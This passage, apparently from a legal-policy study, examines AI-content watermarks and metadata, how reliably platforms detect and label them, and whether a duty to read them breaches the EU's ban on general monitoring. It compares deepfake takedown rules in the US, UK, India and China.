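Google's SynthID-Text, which has marked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024, works differently. The model draws several candidates for the next token (a word or part of a word). The key and the preceding words determine a number for each candidate, and the candidates enter a knockout tournament, where higher numbers tend to win. The detector recomputes the numbers for the whole text and averages them. Anthropic uses a version of this method for its Claude models. The company's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that the mark changes only the source of the randomness used to choose between equally good words.

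The method leaves only a weak mark where the model has few words to choose from. Nemecek and colleagues tested the open-source version of SynthID-Text on two open-weight models, using 500 general questions and 364 programming problems. With the detector set to wrongly flag 1 per cent of unmarked texts, it recognised 39 per cent of marked texts at 200 tokens, roughly 150 words of English, and 56 to 59 per cent at 400. On computer code it did barely better than chance. They used the simplest detector, and Google also supplies a trained one, so the companies' own systems may perform better, but nobody outside those companies can check.

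Earlier studies found that light editing leaves enough of the watermark to detect, paraphrasing with a second model weakens it considerably, and translation removes it. Most social media posts are far shorter than 150 words, so a platform would gain little from reading text watermarks. With a 1 per cent error rate, a platform that received ten million human-written posts a day would also falsely label 100,000 of them as AI-generated.

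### How often the label appears

In March 2026 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, made more than 200 images and videos with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI and posted them on five platforms that had promised to label synthetic content. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67 per cent, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 out of 105. All except Instagram had improved since Indicator's October 2025 audit, when the five platforms together labelled 169 of 516 posts.

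The failures had several causes. Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to pictures from its own generator, and the outcome also depended on the device that uploaded the file. By contrast, LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC, a standards body for the news media. So platforms can read marks reliably when generators add them consistently.

AI generators often don't mark their output adequately. Rijsbosch and colleagues examined 50 widely used image generators before the AI Act's duties applied and found adequate watermarking in 38 per cent and adequate deepfake labels in 8 per cent. In August 2026, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS looked for the public detectors that new rules in California and the EU require. Seven of 13 companies did not appear to have one. Only one of the detectors they found recognised every picture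 made by its own company's tool. According to Indicator, only 82 of the roughly 190 signatories to the EU's marking code signed the part that commits them to building a detector.

Unlike most private users, advertisers may have to disclose deepfakes, but they hardly do better. Rijo (2026), in *Only 2 of 3,379 AI-flagged Meta ad files disclosed AI use*, reports a Resemble AI study of 509 brands on Facebook and Instagram. One file in 11 contained AI-generated media, and 70 per cent of this material was meant to look real. The count depends on how accurately Resemble AI flagged the files, and not every flagged file would be a deepfake in the legal sense. Even so, detection errors are unlikely to explain why only two of the 3,379 flagged files disclosed AI use.

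These figures all predate 2 December 2026, when the transition period for older generators ended. The share of marked files may since have risen.

### Why a missing mark proves nothing

A file may lack a mark because its generator never added one or because the mark was lost before upload. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists ordinary causes, such as an older model, a short passage, a heavy edit or a screenshot. OpenAI's verification tool therefore gives no verdict when it finds no mark.

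Open-weight models create a lasting gap. A mark like SynthID-Image is added after the model has made the picture, so anyone who runs a model on their own computer can skip this step. Rijsbosch and colleagues mention research by Meta and others on building the mark into the generation process, which would make it harder to switch off. But Puccetti (2026) points out in *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, an expert study for the Commission, that individuals can retrain open-weight models. Retraining could weaken a built-in mark too. The operator of an undressing app has even less reason to mark anything, since the AI Act already forbids the app and a mark would help victims prove what it did.

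Even when a file is marked, the platform may not be able to read the mark. Pictures and sound are easier to check. Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone on 7 October 2026, and Simons (2026) reports in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that it recognises marks from Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and the Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow. Text has no common detector. Anthropic's key detects only Claude's mark, and OpenAI uses its own method, textGrain. Anthropic also limits access to its text detector to groups such as regulators, researchers and the media, and to some businesses that must check their own use of Claude. An ordinary forum would probably not qualify, so it could not comply with a duty to read such marks.

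Puccetti suggests that a trusted authority could run a central verifier. The verifier would look for signed metadata and, if it found none, pass the text to every participating company's detector. This would solve the access problem, but platforms that used it for every upload would send all their users' posts to outside companies.

In the example of 100 million daily uploads, 2.5 million of the 5 million synthetic files are labelled. This lowers the synthetic share of unlabelled files from 5 per cent to 2.6 per cent, so a missing label makes a picture only somewhat more likely to be genuine. The unlabelled fakes will also include most of those made to deceive, so a viewer who trusts every unlabelled picture may be worse off than before.

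### False and revealing marks

Someone can try to discredit a genuine photograph by forging a mark on it. Puccetti found that marks which survive editing are open to forgery, because an attacker can change a marked text without removing the mark, making harmful words seem to come from the company that marked it. Digitally signed metadata resist forgery but are easy to remove. Combining the two does not solve the problem, because an attacker can delete the metadata and then alter the text.

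A genuine mark can also mislead. Anthropic warns that its mark shows that Claude processed something, which may only mean that Claude translated or converted it. Similarly, somebody could ask an AI tool to brighten a real photograph of police violence and obtain a genuine AI mark. A platform that labelled the photograph "made with AI" because of that mark would help anyone who wanted people to dismiss it.

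Metadata may also reveal too much about the person who made the file. Masnick, writing on the blog Techdirt in August 2026, retells a scenario from WITNESS about a documentary filmmaker whose C2PA software asked for her name, email address and country when she installed it. If she anonymously passes footage of corporate wrongdoing to journalists, the metadata might identify her, even though she never used AI. Watermarks can carry extra information too. Gowal and colleagues use a hidden code to distinguish models and users. Nemecek and colleagues add that a company could identify its customers by giving each one a separate key, and that no outsider could detect this. Anthropic says its text watermark does not identify anyone.

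### Would a duty to read marks be general monitoring?

No EU law requires platforms to read provenance marks, but China already requires platforms to check uploads for them. If a Member State copied that rule, or the Commission insisted on it when enforcing a very large platform's risk duties, a court would have to decide whether Article 8 DSA permits it.

Article 8 forbids general obligations to seek signs of illegal activity. An AI mark usually isn't one, because most synthetic content is lawful. But a company breaks the AI Act if it publishes a deepfake without disclosing that it is one, so a machine-readable mark on an advert with no visible label points to a possible offence. Article 8 would probably bar a general duty to read marks to catch such companies, but this part of it would not cover a duty to read them only to inform viewers.

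The article's ban on monitoring stored information applies whatever the purpose, and a duty to check every upload, from all users and without a time limit, roughly fits that ban. *McFadden* and Senftleben and Angelopoulos's stricter reading support this conclusion. The case for the duty is also weaker because synthetic content is lawful. In *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, the Court let a host search everyone's posts because a judge had found a particular insult illegal, but there is no such finding against a marked holiday picture.

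Supporters of the duty can question whether reading a mark is monitoring, since software that already opens and compresses each upload only has to read one more field, which reveals nothing about what the picture shows. In *Coyote System*, the Court accepted a prohibition as specific partly because the app could apply it without examining the content of drivers' messages. The platform also does not have to assess independently whether a file is synthetic, because the generator has already marked it as such, much as rightholders in *Poland v Parliament and Council* supplied the information about their works.

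This argument works better for metadata than for watermarks. A manifest is separate from the picture, and software can read it without analysing the picture's content, apart from computing a hash. A watermark decoder has to process the pixels of every photograph or the words of every post. Even if it returns only a yes or no, the platform has analysed all its users' content in a way it would not otherwise need to. Gowal and colleagues expect decoders to check most of what people share online, including on social media. The ban does not apply to companies that choose to do this, but a legal duty to do it looks more like general monitoring the more content it covers.

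The possible duties differ as follows. The answers are inferences, since no court has ruled on any of them.

| Duty on the platform | What it does with each upload | Likely answer under Article 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve marks | Stops deleting them when it compresses the file | Allowed |
| Show a label when signed metadata report AI | Reads data attached to the file | Probably allowed |
| Run watermark decoders | Analyses the content for a hidden signal | Undecided |
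| Find synthetic content without marks | Estimates the origin from the content | Probably barred |

The duty to preserve marks is the easiest to defend because it concerns how the platform itself handles files. It also doesn't have to expose the filmmaker, if the law requires platforms to keep only the statement that AI made or altered the file and lets them delete names and locations.

The EU legislature could settle the matter by passing a law that requires platforms to read marks at upload. That law would have to respect the Charter. Labelling content does not block it, so it interferes with free expression less than the copyright filters that the Court has upheld. The law would still need a quick way to contest wrong labels, which the DSA does not clearly offer.

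The undressing app probably left no mark on the accountant's picture, so a duty of this kind would be unlikely to help the image forum find it. If the app did leave one, the mark would support her notice by confirming that AI had produced or altered the picture, but the forum would still have only her word that she never consented.

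## How other countries settle the same conflict

The United States, the United Kingdom, India and China have no statute like Article 8 DSA, though they face the same deepfakes and often regulate the same companies. Under American law, a platform's duty to act still begins when the victim reports a picture. British and Indian law require some platforms to search for illegal or synthetic files themselves, and Chinese law requires platforms to check every upload for AI marks.

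### United States: removal on request

In the United States, Section 230, which dates from 1996, protects online services more thoroughly than the EU's hosting exemption, because a service keeps the protection even after it learns of an illegal post. A person defamed by a post usually cannot sue the site, even after repeated complaints. Exceptions include federal criminal law and intellectual property. Section 230 also covers only information that somebody else provided, so the maker of an undressing app may not be protected. American hosts risk little by leaving posts up, so they have little reason to search them and have had less need of a ban on monitoring.

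Other rules limit compulsory searching. The federal statute that requires companies to report the child abuse material they find explicitly does not require them to look for it. The Fourth Amendment requires the government to get a warrant for most searches, so if a law forced companies to scan, courts might treat them as agents of the government and exclude the evidence. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court relied on the First Amendment's protection of free speech to overturn a bookseller's conviction under an ordinance that punished him for stocking an obscene book whether or not he knew its contents. The Court reasoned that such a rule would lead booksellers to sell only books they had inspected, so the public would lose access to lawful books too. The EU legislature feared much the same over-blocking when it adopted its ban on general monitoring.

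The U.S. Congress has since imposed a removal duty for intimate images in the *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025). The Act also makes it a crime to knowingly publish a realistic sexual fake of an identifiable adult without consent, if the publisher intends or causes harm and the picture is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. The offence would cover the classmate, whom the bans in the EU's AI Act do not reach. But Shultz and colleagues observe that perpetrators are often hard to identify even in countries with such laws.

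The platform duties began on 19 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Notice and removal process requirement for platforms*. To have an intimate picture removed, the person shown in it, or someone acting for her, sends the platform a signed request with the picture's location, her contact details and a brief statement that she believes in good faith that she did not consent. The platform must then remove the picture within 48 hours. The duty covers deepfakes because the Act defines a "digital forgery" as a kind of intimate depiction. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the duty, and the Act gives victims no right to sue a platform that ignores their requests.

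Within the same 48 hours, the platform must make "reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". If "known" means copies the platform has already noticed, it never has to search, but "identify" would then add little, so the platform arguably has to look for files that match the reported one. Because the phrase is ambiguous, Mondaq's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* suggests that platforms consider hashing. The National Law Review advises them to review their filters, although the Act does not expressly require any. On either reading, the duty is narrower than the order in *Glawischnig-Piesczek*, because it leaves out altered copies and does not require platforms to prevent the picture from being uploaded again later.

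Civil liberties groups, including EFF, opposed the removal rules on First Amendment grounds while Congress was debating them. The Act's wording supports several of their complaints. The criminal offence exempts matters of public concern, but the removal duty does not, so it could cover a news photograph of a naked protester. A platform that removes a picture in good faith is immune from claims even if the picture turns out to be lawful, provided that the facts made its publication look unlawful. A platform that leaves a picture up has no such immunity. The uploader has no right to contest the removal, whereas American copyright law lets uploaders file a counter-notice and penalises knowingly false claims. Some law firm summaries mention secure identity verification, but the Act requires only a signature and contact details from the person requesting removal, which an impostor could supply.

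In the Act's defence, it covers a narrow class of images that do serious harm, and the FTC can act only against a platform that fails to "reasonably comply". This defence answers the objection fairly well for a picture like the accountant's, but less well for lawful nudes, because a platform that wrongly deletes them risks almost nothing.

### United Kingdom: a regulator that recommends filters

Brexit ended the ban on general monitoring in the United Kingdom. The 2002 regulations that implemented the e-Commerce Directive there copied the hosting exemption but not the ban in Article 15, which bound the country as a Member State. EU law stopped applying at the end of 2020, which left Parliament free to pass the Online Safety Act 2023.

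Section 10 of that Act requires services on which users share content to take proportionate measures to prevent people from encountering "priority illegal content", including intimate images shared without consent. This duty applies before anyone complains. The regulator, Ofcom, recommends measures in codes of practice. Companies may use other methods, but Ofcom (2026) warned in September that companies that don't use hash matching must prove that their own systems work. Article 35 DSA leaves the largest platforms a similar choice, but Ofcom has named the tool it expects.

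In Britain, Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 18 May recommended that certain services match uploads against a database at least as good as StopNCII's, and the measure took effect on 30 September. After a match, the service must make an "illegal content judgement", which means deciding for itself whether the picture is probably illegal. The Court of Justice has refused to let EU law impose that task on hosts.

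Ofcom's *Enforcement programme into measures being taken by services* (2026) gives the first results. By 26 October the regulator had approached 25 high-risk services and opened investigations into the providers of two unnamed adult sites. Several services were adopting StopNCII's system, and several others had blocked British visitors. Blocking spares the operator the cost of a filter, but British adults lose access to all the lawful material on the site, and a victim's picture stays online for everyone else.

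Ofcom's *Statement* (2026) of 16 November recommends that some services go beyond matching and use technology that can detect child abuse images nobody has identified before. It also extends hash matching to terrorist content and, for child abuse material, to more services. The measures still have to pass through Parliament. Ofcom plans to consult in spring 2027 on using proactive technology against a broader range of harms. Article 8 would be an obstacle for an EU regulator that tried to take the same steps.

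Ofcom can also order a particular service to use accredited technology against terrorist content or child abuse. The technology must meet minimum standards of accuracy, but according to its annual report for 2025, Ofcom was still preparing its advice to the government on what those standards should be.

Parliament added a deadline in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on 29 April 2026, according to MLex's *Online platforms, AI providers face tighter UK duties* (2026). The UK government's *Crime and Policing Act overarching factsheet* describes a duty to remove reported intimate images as soon as reasonably practical and within 48 hours. When the government proposed the rule, it explained that the duty also covers content that is "the same, or substantially the same" as the reported image. Unlike the American rule, the duty therefore covers cropped or compressed copies. Executives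 who fail without a reasonable excuse to remove such images after an order from Ofcom face fines or imprisonment (Kingsley Napley, 2026).

### India: from court orders to a three-hour limit

India's Supreme Court once gave hosts protection much like the EU ban. Section 79 of the Information Technology Act exempts hosts from liability unless they have actual knowledge of unlawful content. In *Shreya Singhal v. Union of India* (2015), which JURIST's *India dispatch* (2025) calls a landmark, the Court held that only a court order or a government notification counts as actual knowledge. It did not want companies such as Google and Facebook to judge millions of complaints themselves. The Court of Justice had a similar concern when it ruled out independent assessments.

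The protection weakened as government notices became easier to send. Officials can ask platforms to remove content through an online portal called Sahyog. X challenged the system in the Karnataka High Court, arguing that thousands of officials could now send notices without the safeguards the Supreme Court had required. The government replied that the portal merely put hosts' existing duties into practice, according to Supreme Today's *Content Regulation and Intermediary Liability*. The High Court rejected X's petition in September 2025. According to the law firm AMLEGALS, hosts risk losing their exemption if they ignore the portal's notices. X appealed, and the case was still pending in March 2026.

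In February 2026 India's government amended the rules that hosts must follow to keep the exemption. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* lists a three-hour deadline for removing flagged content, compulsory labels and provenance data for synthetic material, and wider duties to detect it proactively. The old deadline was 36 hours. Outlook Business' *Social Media Platforms Get 3 Hours to Remove Unlawful, AI Content* (2026) explains that the new one applies to all unlawful content, whether or not AI made it. Sensitive complaints, such as those about intimate images, have a two-hour limit. Companies had ten days to prepare.

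The detection duty falls mainly on social media services with at least five million registered users in India. They must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical means to verify the answer. To verify that a picture is not synthetic, a platform has to examine it, so it must inspect practically every upload. Under EU law this would almost certainly count as general monitoring. The final rules exclude routine and good-faith uses, according to Mondaq's *MeitY notifies the IT Amendment Rules 2026*. Ordinary retouching therefore needs no label, but the software still has to examine a retouched photograph to determine that it is exempt.

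Figures on the effects are scarce. *Karnataka HC seeks Union government's response on X Corp petition* (The South First, 2026) reports that X told the Karnataka court it had received 29,118 government requests in the first half of 2025. That is about 160 a day, or 20 every three hours. The count predates the new deadline and does not show how many requests concerned deepfakes or lawful posts.

One possible wrongful removal has reached the courts. Instagram restricted two short videos in which the legal news service LiveLaw reported on Supreme Court proceedings. LiveLaw asked the Delhi High Court to restore them and also challenged the compulsory automated blocking (LiveLaw, 2026). On 19 November the court issued notice, calling for a response without yet deciding whether the restriction was wrong. In a deepfake case in Gujarat, X asked the High Court in August to modify a direction to join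 Sahyog (LiveLaw, *X Moves Gujarat High Court Seeking Modification Of Direction*, 2026).

### China: checking every upload for marks

Chinese law takes the opposite approach to the EU's. Article 49 of the Cybersecurity Law (translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University) requires network operators to strengthen their management of what users publish. When they find prohibited information, they must immediately stop its transmission, delete it, keep records and report it to the authorities. The law sets no limit on how extensively operators may have to search for it.

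The Chinese central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) have added rules for AI since 1 September 2025. Generators must put metadata in every synthetic file and, where content might mislead the public, a visible label as well. Platforms must check the metadata of uploads, and the label they show depends on what they find:

- If the metadata identify the file as synthetic, the label states this as a fact.
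- If there are no such metadata but the user declares the file synthetic, the label says that it may be.
- If there is neither, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI, the label says that it is suspected to be synthetic.

The platform then adds its own name or code and a reference number to the metadata, so the system also makes content traceable.

It is less clear whether platforms must search for traces when the metadata are missing. In an article translated in Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules*, Yu Yonghe, an official at the internet regulator, writes that detection is not compulsory, because many platforms lack the technology. *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), by Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab, instead describes active detection as a duty. The wording supports Yu's reading, since the third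 rule applies only once a platform has detected something. In practice the difference may be small, because the regulator repeatedly campaigns against unlabelled content and a platform that never checks for it is an obvious target.

Yu reports that major platforms labelled more than 220 million items in the first four months, or roughly 1.8 million a day. In a survey one month after the rules began, 60 per cent of respondents said the labels were an effective warning. These are preliminary official figures, and they do not show how many labels were correct.

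After ten months, Qian found that clearly AI-generated videos still circulated without labels on WeChat and Rednote, a social network with over nine million posts a day. Users also complained that platforms had flagged their own writing as AI-generated, and some digital artists began livestreaming their work to prove they had made it. Qian cites a test in which commercial detectors scored 91 per cent on fully synthetic images but 55 per cent when AI had changed only part of a photograph, as the classmate's app did. The Chinese standard specifies how a label must look but not how accurately platforms must detect unlabelled content.

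Much of this evidence comes from complaints and one researcher's observations, so it shows that errors happen but not how often. Traders sell tools that strip labels, although the measures forbid this, and Qian argues that wrongful flags increase demand for these tools.

### The price of a ban and of its absence

| | Ban on general monitoring | Who must act | Trigger | Deadline | Proactive detection |
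|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Yes | Hosts, with extra duties for the largest | Knowledge, usually from a notice | None fixed for deepfakes | No general duty |
| United States | No, but constitutional limits | Platforms with users' content | Signed request | 48 hours | At most, identical copies of a reported picture |
| United Kingdom | No | Services where users share content | Risk of illegal content, or a report | 48 hours after a report | Yes, mainly hash matching |
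| India | No | Hosts, with extra duties for large social media | Official notice, complaint or upload | Two or three hours | Yes, to verify users' declarations |
| China | No | Generators, app stores, platforms and users | Upload, or discovery of prohibited content | Immediately after discovery | Metadata check; further detection disputed |

The American and British 48-hour limits run from a report, so the EU could copy them without requiring general monitoring. The ban therefore does not explain why the EU has no fixed deadline. The length of a deadline matters more for free speech than for the ban. The French Constitutional Council expected a 24-hour limit to lead platforms to delete whatever people reported, and India allows only three hours. That may be enough time to recognise a fake nude, but not to decide whether a political satire is unlawful.

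Abandoning the ban would not have reliably spared the accountant her four days either. In the United States, no platform has to look for the picture before she complains. A British forum might have to compare it with StopNCII's list, but a new fake would not be on that list. An Indian platform's tools might detect that AI had altered the picture, but they could easily miss the edit.

A Chinese forum would be the most likely to block the deepfake, because China prohibits all pornography. A nudity filter can remove the picture there without anyone checking whether the woman consented. A country that allows adults to publish nudes of themselves cannot rely on the same method, because the filter would also remove lawful pictures.

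The lack of a ban matters most for what regulators can demand later. Ofcom moved from matching known child abuse images to matching intimate images of adults, and then to searching for unknown abuse images, within two years and under the same Act. Each step has a serious justification, but the UK has no rule like Article 8 that would force Parliament to debate where to stop. The EU's ban has a drawback too. Its regulators cannot simply order a host to match uploads against StopNCII's list, although this is one of the least intrusive searches and would spare some victims a second round of abuse.

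Nobody can yet compare these drawbacks reliably. The American Act does not require platforms to publish how many requests they receive or refuse. Ofcom's updates give the number of services it has contacted, but not how many pictures those services have blocked or how many they blocked by mistake. India's figures cover requests and China's cover labels, but neither include an error rate. The DSA requires all but the smaller hosts to report on the accuracy of their automated moderation, though the companies calculate those figures themselves. The British experiment comes closest to a test of compulsory matching, but it is barely two months old. Without figures from before September, it will be hard to tell whether fewer victims find their pictures online.
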